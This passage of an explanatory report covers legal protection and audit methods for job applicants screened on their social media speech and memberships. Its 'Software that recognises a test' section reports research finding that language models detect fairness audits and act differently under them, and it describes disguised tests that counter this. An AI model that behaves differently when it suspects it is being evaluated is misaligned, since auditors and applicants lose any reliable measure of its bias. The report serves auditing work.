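| New York | Campaigning or raising money for a candidate, standing for office, leisure activities, union membership | Yes |
| North Dakota | Lawful activity outside work that does not directly conflict with the employer's essential business interests | Yes |
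| District of Columbia | Political affiliation | Yes |
| Colorado | Lawful activity outside work | No, only dismissal |
| Connecticut | Speech of the kind the First Amendment protects | No, only discipline and dismissal |

These laws are narrower than they look. New York's definition of political activity does not include arguing with politicians on X, so it probably would not help Martin. It also does not mention marching in a demonstration, which Sullivan & Cromwell asked applicants about. In Colorado, the bank could reject Martin for an online post, but it could not fire him for the same post a week after hiring him. None of the laws exempts decisions based on a vendor's report, but the applicant has to prove that the protected activity was the reason for the rejection.

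EU discrimination law does not cover political opinions. The directive on equal treatment in employment covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that "belief" does not include political or trade union convictions. Member states may go further, and France forbids employers from excluding anyone from recruitment because of their political opinions or union activities.

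The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, protects speech and association directly. People bring cases against states, but a state can lose for failing to protect someone from a private employer. In *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), Serco, a private company, had dismissed a bus driver after he won a council seat for the far-right British National Party. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because British law gave him no effective way to challenge the dismissal, as he had worked there for less than a year.

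In *Melike v. Turkey* (2021), the Court considered the case of Selma Melike, a contract cleaner at Turkey's education ministry who had lost her job for liking Facebook posts that criticised the authorities, called for protests or accused teachers of abusing pupils. The Court found that Turkey had violated her freedom of expression. It reasoned that a like expresses sympathy for a post but does not actively spread it. It also criticised the Turkish courts for not examining what the posts meant in context, how many people had seen her likes, and whether they had caused any disruption at work. The bank could not answer the same questions from a report that lists Martin's likes without their context.

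Melike already had a job, and job applicants are less protected under the Convention. In two German cases from 1986, *Glasenapp* and *Kosiek*, the Court found no interference with free expression because the disputes concerned access to the civil service. It has since been more willing to protect people seeking a position. In *Cimperšek v. Slovenia* (2020), it found a violation where a ministry had refused to appoint a man as a court expert partly because of his blog. The ministry was a public body, so the case does not establish that states must stop private firms from rejecting applicants over their blogs.

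In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects applicants' religious and philosophical beliefs. Support for a political party is not protected, but a developed political philosophy may be. *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025) concerned a school worker dismissed over Facebook posts. The Court of Appeal held that an employer who objects to how someone expressed a protected belief must show that its response was proportionate. In 2024 an employment tribunal found that a charity had discriminated against Felix Ngole, a Christian social worker, by withdrawing a job offer after learning of his comments about homosexuality. After *Redfearn*, Parliament gave employees the right, from their first day of work, to challenge a dismissal for their political opinions, but it gave applicants no similar right.

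### Union membership

Union supporters have much better legal protection than people with political opinions. The American National Labor Relations Act forbids most private employers to discriminate in hiring to discourage union membership, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Phelps Dodge v. NLRB* (1941) that this protects people who have never worked for the firm. The act also covers applicants mistaken for union supporters. It protects employees who discuss pay and conditions even if no union is involved, so an employer could break the act by rejecting people for criticising a former employer online.

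Applicants generally have to show that the employer was hiring, that they were qualified, and that hostility to unions contributed to the decision. Applicants who get an automatic rejection will rarely have evidence of that hostility. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel proposed treating some intrusive monitoring and automated management as presumptively illegal, but an acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

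Germany's constitution prohibits even private employers from taking measures that impair the right to join a union. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 1987 that an employer may not require an applicant to leave their union as a condition of being hired. Some firms in Nüß's experiment therefore probably broke the law when they passed over applicants with a union membership. He could detect the penalty because he sent thousands of applications, but a real applicant would struggle to detect it from a single rejection.

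In Britain, an act of 1992 forbids employers to refuse someone a job because they belong to a union. After the discovery of the construction blacklist, regulations in 2010 also made it unlawful to compile, use, sell or supply a list of union members or activists in order to discriminate against them. A person rejected for a job because of such a list can claim at least £5,000 from the employer.

These regulations apply more easily to a card index than to a social media check. They apply only if someone made the list with a view to discrimination, and a vendor could say that it compiles reports for general use. They cover current and former union members and people who have taken part in union activities, but not people who software predicts will join a union.

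The Employment Rights Act 2025 prepares the way for broader rules. According to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, these will cover:

- lists created by predictive technology
- lists compiled by third parties
- lists made without discriminatory intent but used to discriminate.

The government expects the change to take effect in 2027. According to the UK government's *Factsheet*, the act broadens the protections "which may be made in regulations", so the new ban and its exact scope will depend on those regulations. If they follow the plan, an employer could no longer defend a list of likely union supporters by pointing out that a vendor had produced it for another purpose. Because the rules concern unions, they would not affect an employer that screened out members of disability groups.

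### Disability

Disability law restricts what an employer may find out as well as how it decides. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), employers with 15 or more staff may not ask whether an applicant has a disability before making a job offer. The EEOC takes this to include asking third parties, such as the applicant's relatives or doctor. It is less clear whether reading an applicant's public posts counts as an inquiry, since the recruiter has not asked anyone a question. Hiring a vendor to look for signs of illness would be harder to defend. Britain's Equality Act similarly restricts asking about an applicant's health before an offer, and it is also unclear whether that covers searches.

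The ADA also forbids selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", unless they are related to the job and necessary to the business. Because the statute refers to "an individual", an applicant does not have to prove a gap between groups. In the earlier example of separate cut-offs, the system selected 30% of both disabled and non-disabled applicants. Each of the 200 disabled people with a post about disability could still complain that an irrelevant criterion had cut their chance from 80% to 30%. The EEOC explained in 2022 that this rule differs from the usual statistical comparisons. It took that guidance off its website in January 2025, but the statute still applies.

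California's rules on automated decision systems expressly deal with proxies, which they define as characteristics closely correlated with a protected one. Membership of an epilepsy group could easily qualify, so the rules fit Khan and colleagues' example better than a law that mentions only disability.

Applicants may be able to sue the maker of the software as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants rejected by several companies are suing Workday, which supplied the companies' screening tools. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California law and a federal ban on disability discrimination, The Next Web reports in *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the California claims could proceed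 because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state.

The judge dismissed part of the case and decided only that the remaining claims could continue. If the applicants win, screening vendors will find it harder to avoid liability by leaving the final decision to the employer, as Fama and Ferretly do.

### Background reports and the Eightfold suit

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 is the American law that applies most directly to a vendor's report. It covers reports on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" when an employer uses them to decide whom to hire. In 2011 staff at the Federal Trade Commission treated Social Intelligence, now part of Fama, as a consumer reporting agency under the act.

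If the bank orders such a report on Martin, it must tell him in a separate document and get his written permission. If it plans to reject him because of the report, it must first send him a copy and a summary of his rights. He can dispute a mistake, and the agency then usually has 30 days to investigate. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, so Martin could have a claim against it if it attaches a stranger's account to his file.

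For most jobs paying under $75,000 a year, a consumer report may not contain adverse information more than seven years old, apart from criminal convictions. Phyllo's offer to search 20 years of posts would be hard to reconcile with that limit if its product counts as a consumer report.

The FCRA doesn't forbid the bank to reject Martin for an opinion that the report describes accurately. It doesn't apply at all if a recruiter looks him up personally, because no agency has supplied a report.

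A lawsuit against Eightfold, which sells hiring software, raises the question of whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers scores as well as conventional background checks. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), a complaint filed in California in January, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that the company rates applicants from 0 to 5 by their "likelihood of success". They say it gathers third-party information, including social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert".

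Kistler and Bhaumik argue that these ratings are consumer reports and that Eightfold therefore owed applicants notice, a copy of their reports and a chance to correct errors. They point out that Congress was already worried about computers in 1970, when one speaker feared that people would become "impersonal 'blips'" in an unthinking machine.

Eightfold disputes both the facts and the law. It says it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. It told HR Brew that it uses data that applicants submit and data that its customers authorise, and that candidates can view and correct errors (*AI powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data*, 2026). Eightfold and the plaintiffs may disagree partly because they define social media differently, since the complaint quotes Eightfold describing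 LinkedIn and GitHub as public sources of its data.

In April 2026 Eightfold AI asked a federal court to dismiss the case. It argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that in a July brief the company also denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports.

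The answer matters beyond Eightfold, because an employer could replace a vendor's report with software that reads posts and produces only a score. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the act could cover a company that scores applicants using data from other employers or public sources. The bureau withdrew this advice in May 2025, which left applicants' protection in what FindLaw calls a "legal grey area", though courts can still interpret the act the same way. A complete victory for Kistler and Bhaumik would give applicants a right to see and correct their ratings, but it would not limit which opinions or memberships may lower them.

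### European rules on sensitive information

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids collecting or otherwise processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership or health, unless an exception applies. It protects job applicants and binds both employers and vendors. Britain kept the same list after leaving the EU.

The ban also covers inferences. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data are sensitive even if they reveal a protected fact only indirectly, as when a spouse's name indicates someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct. If software wrongly infers from Martin's memberships that he has epilepsy, the inference still counts as health data.

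An employer will usually look to one of two exceptions. It could ask for explicit consent, but regulators doubt that applicants can consent freely when refusing might mean not getting the job. Or it could rely on the exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case the Court limited this exception to people who had deliberately chosen to make the information available to anyone.

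Martin's political posts under his own name on X probably meet that test. His pseudonymous Reddit posts probably do not, because he never chose to publicly connect his name with an epilepsy group. The bank would still need a legitimate reason to use the X posts, and European regulators advised in 2017 that employers should look at an applicant's social media only where it is relevant to the job.

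The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by machine. This rule can apply to a vendor even if its customer makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A bank that rejects everyone a vendor's software flags would be drawing strongly on the software's output. Britain has since loosened its version of the rule but kept stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data.

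These rights are broad, but applicants can use them only if they know their data is being processed. In November 2024 Britain's data protection regulator reported that some of the AI recruitment companies it audited had collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. Some had guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names.

### What audits have to measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of certain hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-average scores, across sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio between the groups' rates.

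An employer can therefore comply with Local Law 144 without measuring how its tool treats people by disability, age, religion, politics, union membership or what they post online. A tool that rejects every union member can still show a perfect ratio of 1 if members are equally common in every group the auditor compares. Labour law prohibits such rejections, but Local Law 144 does not require anyone to check for them.

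The law may not cover a social media check. It applies to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human's conclusion. An employer that reads a Fama report alongside a résumé and an interview could reasonably say that none of these conditions applies. Compliance also seems poor. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers' websites for a 2024 study, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, though some of the employers may have had no tool that the law covers.

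Other American rules are moving towards less measurement. Following the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026, OPM removed the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, from federal hiring regulations. It kept the requirement that selection methods be related to the job, which is a better basis for challenging a penalty for speech than a comparison of racial groups. Colorado replaced its original AI law with narrower duties of notice and disclosure from January 2027, as Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains. Illinois, by contrast, has forbidden employers since January 2026 to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, but its law does not require an audit or include political opinion among the protected characteristics.

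The EU's AI Act could require companies to check whether their hiring software penalizes applicants for their speech. The act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and its exemption for minor tasks does not cover tools that profile individuals. The maker has to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom of expression and association as well as equality. The employer has to provide human oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

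These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027. The act does not specify how companies should measure an effect on speech, so a lot will depend on the technical standards that accompany it.

The act's ban on social scoring has applied to private companies as well as governments since February 2025. It covers systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. A low hiring score based on years of posts in a parents' group comes close to this description. But the act's preamble says the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and employers will argue that recruitment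 is such a purpose. That argument is strong for a check that looks for threats of violence but weak for one that adds up opinions and memberships. A separate ban on inferring political opinions or union membership applies only to biometric data, such as images of faces, so it does not cover the text of a post.

### Martin's case under each system

If the bank's software links Martin to the epilepsy group and the bank turns him down because of it, whether that is legal depends on what the bank inferred from his membership.

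| Reason for the rejection | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank thinks he has epilepsy | Illegal | Illegal in Germany; the EU directive does not mention mistaken beliefs | Illegal |
| The bank knows his daughter has epilepsy | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| The bank dislikes people who join campaigning groups | Legal in most states | Depends on national law | Usually legal |
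| The software marks down all members, and nobody knows why | Members with epilepsy could sue; Martin probably could not | Martin could probably sue | Martin could sue |

The ADA protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. The employer has a defence if the condition is, or would be, both temporary and minor, but believing so is not enough. German law explicitly covers discrimination based on a mistaken assumption. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled for a police officer after a force rejected her transfer application because it wrongly believed she would become disabled.

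If the bank has noticed that Martin's daughter is the one who is ill, he has a claim based on his relationship to her. The ADA forbids discrimination based on a known association with a disabled person. A separate American law on genetic information forbids employers to use an applicant's family medical history, which includes his children's illnesses. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Coleman* (2008), where a mother said her employer had treated her badly because of her disabled son, and British law follows that ruling.

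If the bank merely thinks that people in campaigning groups make difficult employees, it is penalising Martin for association alone. Discrimination law then gives him little help except in places that protect political or off-duty activity. In Europe and Britain he could still argue that the bank had no right to process the information, because his membership suggests something about someone's health regardless of what the bank inferred from it.

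A machine-learning system may lower group members' scores because of a pattern in its training data, without anyone at the bank believing anything about them. In America, a member with epilepsy could challenge the scoring as a criterion that screens out disabled people, but Martin is not disabled and would struggle to show that anyone had regarded him as such. Since January 2024, British law has let people without a protected characteristic sue over a rule that puts them at the same disadvantage as those who have it. In 2025 the Court of Justice extended protection against indirect discrimination to employees who care for a disabled child, which should help Martin elsewhere in Europe. In each place the bank could defend the rule by showing a good enough business reason for it.

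Martin also has to find out what happened. If an American bank relied on a vendor's report, it must send him a copy before rejecting him. If its own software read his posts, the FCRA gives him no rights. In Europe and Britain he can ask for the data the bank holds about him, including any inference that he has epilepsy. A rejected applicant in the EU has no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, but the Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a court may consider an employer's complete refusal to explain as evidence of discrimination.

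## Testing and redesigning a hiring system to protect speech and association

Martin cannot tell from one rejection whether his posts were the reason. An auditor can find out by running a correspondence experiment on the hiring system, changing one post and counting how often the decision changes. This measures $\Delta$ directly, even when every group has the same selection rate.

### Matched profiles and a neutral post

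The auditor writes a varied set of realistic applicant profiles and makes three copies of each, with the same qualifications and work history. One copy has no post, one has the post being tested, such as an argument about disability benefits, and one has a neutral post, perhaps about gardening.

The neutral post is necessary because software can react to extra text whatever its content. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, changed the presentation of résumés without changing the evidence of competence, and the language models they tested still made unstable decisions. If $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_T$ are the selection rates with no post, the neutral post and the test post, then

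$$\Delta = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_T)$$

With rates of 30%, 28% and 25%, $\Delta$ is 5 percentage points. Having any post accounts for 2 of them, and the content of this post accounts for the other 3.

Adding personal details to a résumé can affect a model's choice more than which group those details suggest. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested an ethnicity and a gender. Eighteen language models compared each new version with the original. A model that ignored the additions would have favoured the two versions equally often. On average, the models' overall preference was about 10 percentage points away from an even split, while the gap between the groups they treated best and worst was 6.5 points.

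Tan and colleagues added nothing neutral, because almost any activity has social associations. Gardening, for example, may suggest an older applicant. An auditor can reduce this problem by using several neutral posts and checking that they produce similar results. Another copy with the opposite opinion on disability benefits would show whether the system penalises the topic or the view.

To test a social media check, an outsider would need to put the post on a convincing account for a fictitious person, as Nüß did in Germany. The vendor can test its own product much faster by inserting the post into the data just before the classifier reads it.

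If a recruiter reads the resulting report, testing the software alone is not enough. Suppose the software flags applicants with the post at rate $f_1$ and those without it at rate $f_0$, and a flag lowers the chance of selection by $r$. Then

$$\Delta = (f_1 - f_0) \times r$$

If the software flags 90% of applicants with the post and 5% of the others, and a flag subtracts 20 points, $\Delta$ is 17 points. The vendor can measure the flag rates, but only the employer can measure $r$, by mixing test reports in with real ones. The formula assumes that recruiters respond to all flags alike.

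### Repeated runs and the number of profiles

Hiring software can score the same applicant differently on different occasions. Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the group created ten identical listings for each of two jobs and applied to all ten with the same CV, which described a real staff member.

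Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that one CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 for the same legal job on Talenteria. With a pass mark of 6, two of the ten identical applicants would have failed. Manatal gave a CV written by ChatGPT a 55% match once and a 78% match another time. When the researchers repeated a scripted video interview on Talenteria, the scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

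Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is expected and that human reviewers also disagree about CVs. It said it had since moved to newer OpenAI models and that recruiters could now override the scores. Manatal did not reply. Ten applications per job are too few to estimate how often such variation changes a decision, and Privacy International varied CVs, not social media posts. But an auditor who ran the same CV once with a post and once without it could easily find a gap of more than a point that the post did not cause.

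Running each profile several times averages out variation between runs. The test also needs profiles of different people, because even a thousand runs of one CV show only how the system treats that CV. The jobs should vary too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested for racial and gender bias using 6,007 real job postings.

The number of profiles depends on the size of the penalty the auditor wants to detect. For a fall in the selection rate from $p_1$ = 30% to $p_2$ = 25%, the usual formula gives

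$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21 + 0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

independent profiles for each version. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no penalty, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 5 points. With the neutral version included, the auditor needs about 3,750 profiles. A fall of only 2 points, the size of the average party penalty in Sweden, would take about 8,100 per version.

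Matching can considerably reduce the sample an audit needs. Suppose the auditor submits each fictitious applicant both with and without the post, and the system selects 6% of them only without the post and 1% only with it. The post again lowers the selection rate by 5 percentage points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect the difference. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, warn that these calculations are not straightforward for matched yes-or-no outcomes. The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two versions receive different decisions, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Random scoring makes different decisions more frequent.

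A test that finds no penalty also has a margin of error. If 1,250 independent profiles of each version were selected at the same 30% rate, the true penalty could still plausibly be as high as 3.6 percentage points. The penalty for reposting union messages in Germany was 3.4 points, so a test of this size could miss a penalty that large.

Auditors must repeat the test when the software changes. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so an annual audit could be eleven versions out of date before the next one.

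### Software that recognises a test

Language models can often recognise an audit. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking them to judge applicants for jobs, loans and medical treatment. Some requests asked the models to rank four candidates who were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models ranked all four equal every time, and did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked afterwards about the purpose of such requests, the models usually answered that it was to test for fairness or bias.

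These ties do not show that the same detail would have no effect on a model's rankings in an ordinary applicant pool. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the comparison by giving the four candidates different qualifications and balancing the names across many requests. The models then stopped ranking all four equally, and only 2% of their responses included an unprompted remark that the request was a fairness test. An auditor testing how a system treats speech can similarly include the test post in a pool of applicants with different qualifications.

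As in Rozado's audit, the order of the candidates mattered. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any effect of race that Vohra and Ravikiran measured, so an auditor has to rotate the order. Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by planting known disparities in some of the rankings. The method recovered a large disparity accurately but could not reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero. Planting a known speech penalty would likewise show whether an audit that found no penalty could have detected one.

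### Subgroup fairness

An employer that has only real applicants' records can compare smaller groups, though it cannot rewrite the applicants' posts. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that accepts only black men and white women. If the population is evenly divided, the system accepts half of each race and half of each sex but rejects every black woman.

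They propose a limit for every subgroup that an auditor can define from the protected characteristics. Among qualified applicants, the condition for a subgroup $g$ is

$$\Pr\{g, Y = 1\} \times \big|\Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1\} - \Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid g, Y = 1\}\big| \leq \gamma$$

The first factor is the subgroup's share of all applicants, the second is the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the largest product the auditor will tolerate.

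In the earlier example of 2,000 applicants, the system hired 60% of qualified disabled applicants and 60% of qualified applicants overall, so the gap for disabled people as a whole is zero. The 200 who posted are a tenth of all applicants, and their hiring rate was 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The product of their share and their gap is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, so an auditor who set $\gamma$ at 0.02 would find the violation.

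But the auditor would find it only if posting about disability were one of the protected characteristics. In Kearns and colleagues' model, the auditor sees nothing else about applicants and may not know that other data exist. The auditor also can't protect every possible subgroup, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of the people it misjudged.

Multiplying the gap by the group's size seriously weakens protection for unpopular speech. If only 20 of the 2,000 applicants had posted and the system rejected all of them, the product would be about $0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.006$, well within the limit. Discounting small groups makes statistical sense because their selection rates vary a lot by chance, but people with rare opinions are always a small group. Matched profiles avoid the problem because the auditor can create as many as necessary.

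Checking every combination can also take too much computing. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics can be combined into about a million groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method is guaranteed to find every violation. But ordinary learning algorithms worked well on a real dataset with 18 protected characteristics.

### Counterfactual fairness

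Subgroup fairness compares different people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the same person in an imagined world where a protected characteristic is different. A system is counterfactually fair if the chance of each decision is the same in both:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\}$$

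Here $a$ is the person's actual characteristic, $a'$ is the imagined one, and $U$ stands for background facts that the change does not affect. The calculation needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person influences the others. The auditor estimates $U$ from what is known about the person, changes $A$ from $a$ to $a'$, and recalculates everything that depends on $A$, including the decision.

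Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more likely than others to have accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars without considering race still charges some members of that race more because of their race. The price is therefore not counterfactually fair.

In the 2,000-applicant example, a qualified disabled person who posted about disability had a 30% chance of being hired. Nobody without a disability posted about it, so without the disability this person would not have posted and would have had a 60% chance. A counterfactual fairness test detects this violation even with disability as the only protected characteristic, provided that the causal model includes disability's influence on posting. The test compares chances for each person, so gains for disabled applicants who did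 not post do not offset the loss.

If disability is the only protected characteristic, the method still misses penalties for speech that disability doesn't influence. Kusner and colleagues show that a decision automatically counts as fair if it depends only on facts that the protected characteristic doesn't affect. A system can therefore reject people for criticising a former employer if disabled people are no more likely to do so. It can also reject Martin for joining the epilepsy group, because he joined for his daughter's sake and would have done so whether or not he had epilepsy himself.

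If the post itself is a protected characteristic, $\Delta$ is the difference between the same disabled applicant's 80% chance without the post and 30% chance with it.

| Penalty | Subgroup fairness, disability protected | Subgroup fairness, speech and membership also protected | Counterfactual fairness, disability protected | Counterfactual fairness, speech and membership also protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
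| Posts about disability, offset by gains for silent disabled applicants | Misses it | Detects it if enough people posted | Detects it if the model links disability to posting | Detects it |
| Criticism of a former employer, equally common in both groups | Misses it | Detects it if enough people posted | Misses it | Detects it |
| Martin's membership of the epilepsy group | Misses it | Detects it if the group is large enough | Misses it | Detects it |

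*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must decide which imagined worlds to consider and how close they are to the real one. The objection is strong for disability, because nobody knows how a person's life would have gone without the disability. It is much weaker for a single post, which an auditor can delete. Memberships fall in between, since ten years in a group may have given someone friends and skills that affect the application.

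Before testing with either method, an employer needs to list the speech and associations that the hiring system should not penalize. The employer could start with union membership, religion and health, which the law often protects, then add political opinions and leave out threats and harassment. Some cases, such as a harsh joke about a former manager, will remain disputed, and testing cannot settle whether they belong on the list.

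### Ways to redesign the check

The simplest change is to stop screening applicants' social media, which brings $\Delta$ for online posts to zero if recruiters also stop searching for applicants themselves. The employer may miss threats or harassment, but for most jobs it loses little else, because recruiters' ratings of Facebook profiles did not predict performance. Résumés can still reveal applicants' associations. Those in Tan and colleagues' experiment had no names, yet models could almost always identify the intended ethnicity from the languages, activities and volunteering listed. One applicant had listed volunteering at a mosque. Removing such entries would hide the association but also deny the applicant credit for the work.

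An employer that keeps the social media check can restrict it to listed conduct. Fisher Phillips' *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media* advises employers to look for specific warning signs, such as violent threats, and to avoid vague aims such as "culture fit". If the classifier works, the employer stops penalizing speech outside the list but still penalizes listed conduct, as intended. It also misses misconduct it did not think to list. Broad categories can still penalize candidates for their opinions. For instance, "illegal activity", another of the firm's examples, could cover an arrest at a peaceful demonstration.

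A third party can also remove protected content before the employer sees the report. If recruiters see only a few relevant posts, this can bring $\Delta$ close to zero for everything removed, and the employer loses little apart from the fee and the chance to judge the context itself. Removal works much less well if software then scores all the remaining posts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats by their comments on general topics. On Reddit the model scored 0.80 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. It remained accurate after the researchers filtered out political content with classifiers.

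Those Reddit users were popular members of partisan forums, so ordinary applicants would probably be harder to classify. On a debating site where people had stated their own party, the score was 0.69, which is still far enough above chance for a hiring model to penalise some people for their politics after a vendor has deleted every political post. It is safer for the third party to send the employer only the listed conduct it found, and no score based on anything else.

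Limiting how far back a search goes protects old speech. If an applicant has a 3% chance each year of writing something that the software would flag, the chance of at least one flag is 46% over 20 years, 19% over seven and 6% over two. $\Delta$ falls to zero for posts outside the period and stays the same for recent ones. The employer may miss an old but serious threat, although it could make an exception for such threats. Old speech and associations can still reach the software through proxies, such as a friend's recent repost or a membership from years ago that still appears on the profile. A short period also gives people a reason to stay silent just before they look for work, and people in insecure jobs have that reason all the time because they may need a new job at any moment.

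Letting applicants respond to a finding mainly reduces the harm from mistakes. Martin could point out that an account isn't his, or that he quoted an insult to condemn it. Fisher Phillips recommends giving applicants this chance before the final decision, which takes the employer time and may delay a hire. It doesn't help applicants if the employer rejects them for an opinion the report describes correctly. Responding can also reveal more than the original post did. To explain the photo of the pill box, Martin would have to tell the bank that his daughter has epilepsy.

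Some employers may prefer to tell the software to ignore protected speech. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) includes sample instructions that ask a model not to be biased against political orientations. This wording leaves out union membership and patients' groups, so the employer again needs a list. Instructions are also unreliable. In the earlier experiment with disability awards, they reduced GPT-4's bias but did not remove it. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the gap between groups grew slightly on average when models were asked to explain their choices.

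There is a strong case for leaving social media out when hiring for a job like Martin's, because the employer loses so little. If a job carries a particular risk of violence, the employer could have someone who isn't involved in the hiring decision search recent posts for threats, and let the applicant reply. The employer should then run the matched-profile test again, since a proxy may have kept the penalty in place.

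### Auditing without a list of members

An audit of real applicants may require the information it is meant to protect, such as a list of union members. Guessing membership from applicants' posts would repeat the inference they object to, and a vendor that wants to remove political posts must first build software to find them. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that hiring datasets often lack sensitive attributes, which makes fair hiring algorithms harder to generalise.

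Fictitious profiles avoid most of this problem because the auditor invents the memberships. But these profiles cannot show how common a penalty is among real applicants.

A survey technique called randomised response can estimate how often a hiring system selects union members without recording who belongs to a union. Each applicant privately flips a coin, then answers a question about membership truthfully after heads or says "yes" after tails. Suppose 200 of 2,000 applicants are members, and the system selects 20% of members and 30% of non-members. About 900 non-members say "no", and the system selects 270 of them. About 900 other non-members say "yes" after tails, so the auditor can assume that the system selected about 270 of them too. The system selected 310 of the 1,100 applicants who said "yes". Subtracting the 270 non-members leaves 40 selections among about 200 members, or 20%.

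The auditor learns the penalty, but a "yes" does not identify anyone as a member. The coin flips add a lot of random error, so this method requires many more applicants than asking directly. People who distrust the employer may also refuse to answer, and they may be the ones with the most to lose.

### Applicants who do not know or believe the result

People act on $\tilde{\Delta}$, the penalty they expect, so reducing $\Delta$ to zero does not by itself make anyone freer to speak. He and colleagues cite research in which applicants considered algorithmic recruitment less fair even when it had decided in their favour. They also report that people often misunderstand how such systems work. If Martin still expects to lose 10 points for each topic he writes about, he will drop the same topics as before.

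Employers can publish their rules and audit results, but a notice can also make applicants more afraid to speak. Fisher Phillips suggests telling applicants that the employer may review their public posts. The Swiss experiment described earlier suggests that such a notice could make people less comfortable sharing opinions, even if the review ignores those opinions. A promise not to look at social media at all is clearer than a promise to read everything and disregard the politics. It is also easier to believe, because a single remark from a recruiter about a post would show that the employer had looked.

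Even a believable promise from one bank has little effect on someone applying to ten employers. A law or an industry-wide agreement could change that.

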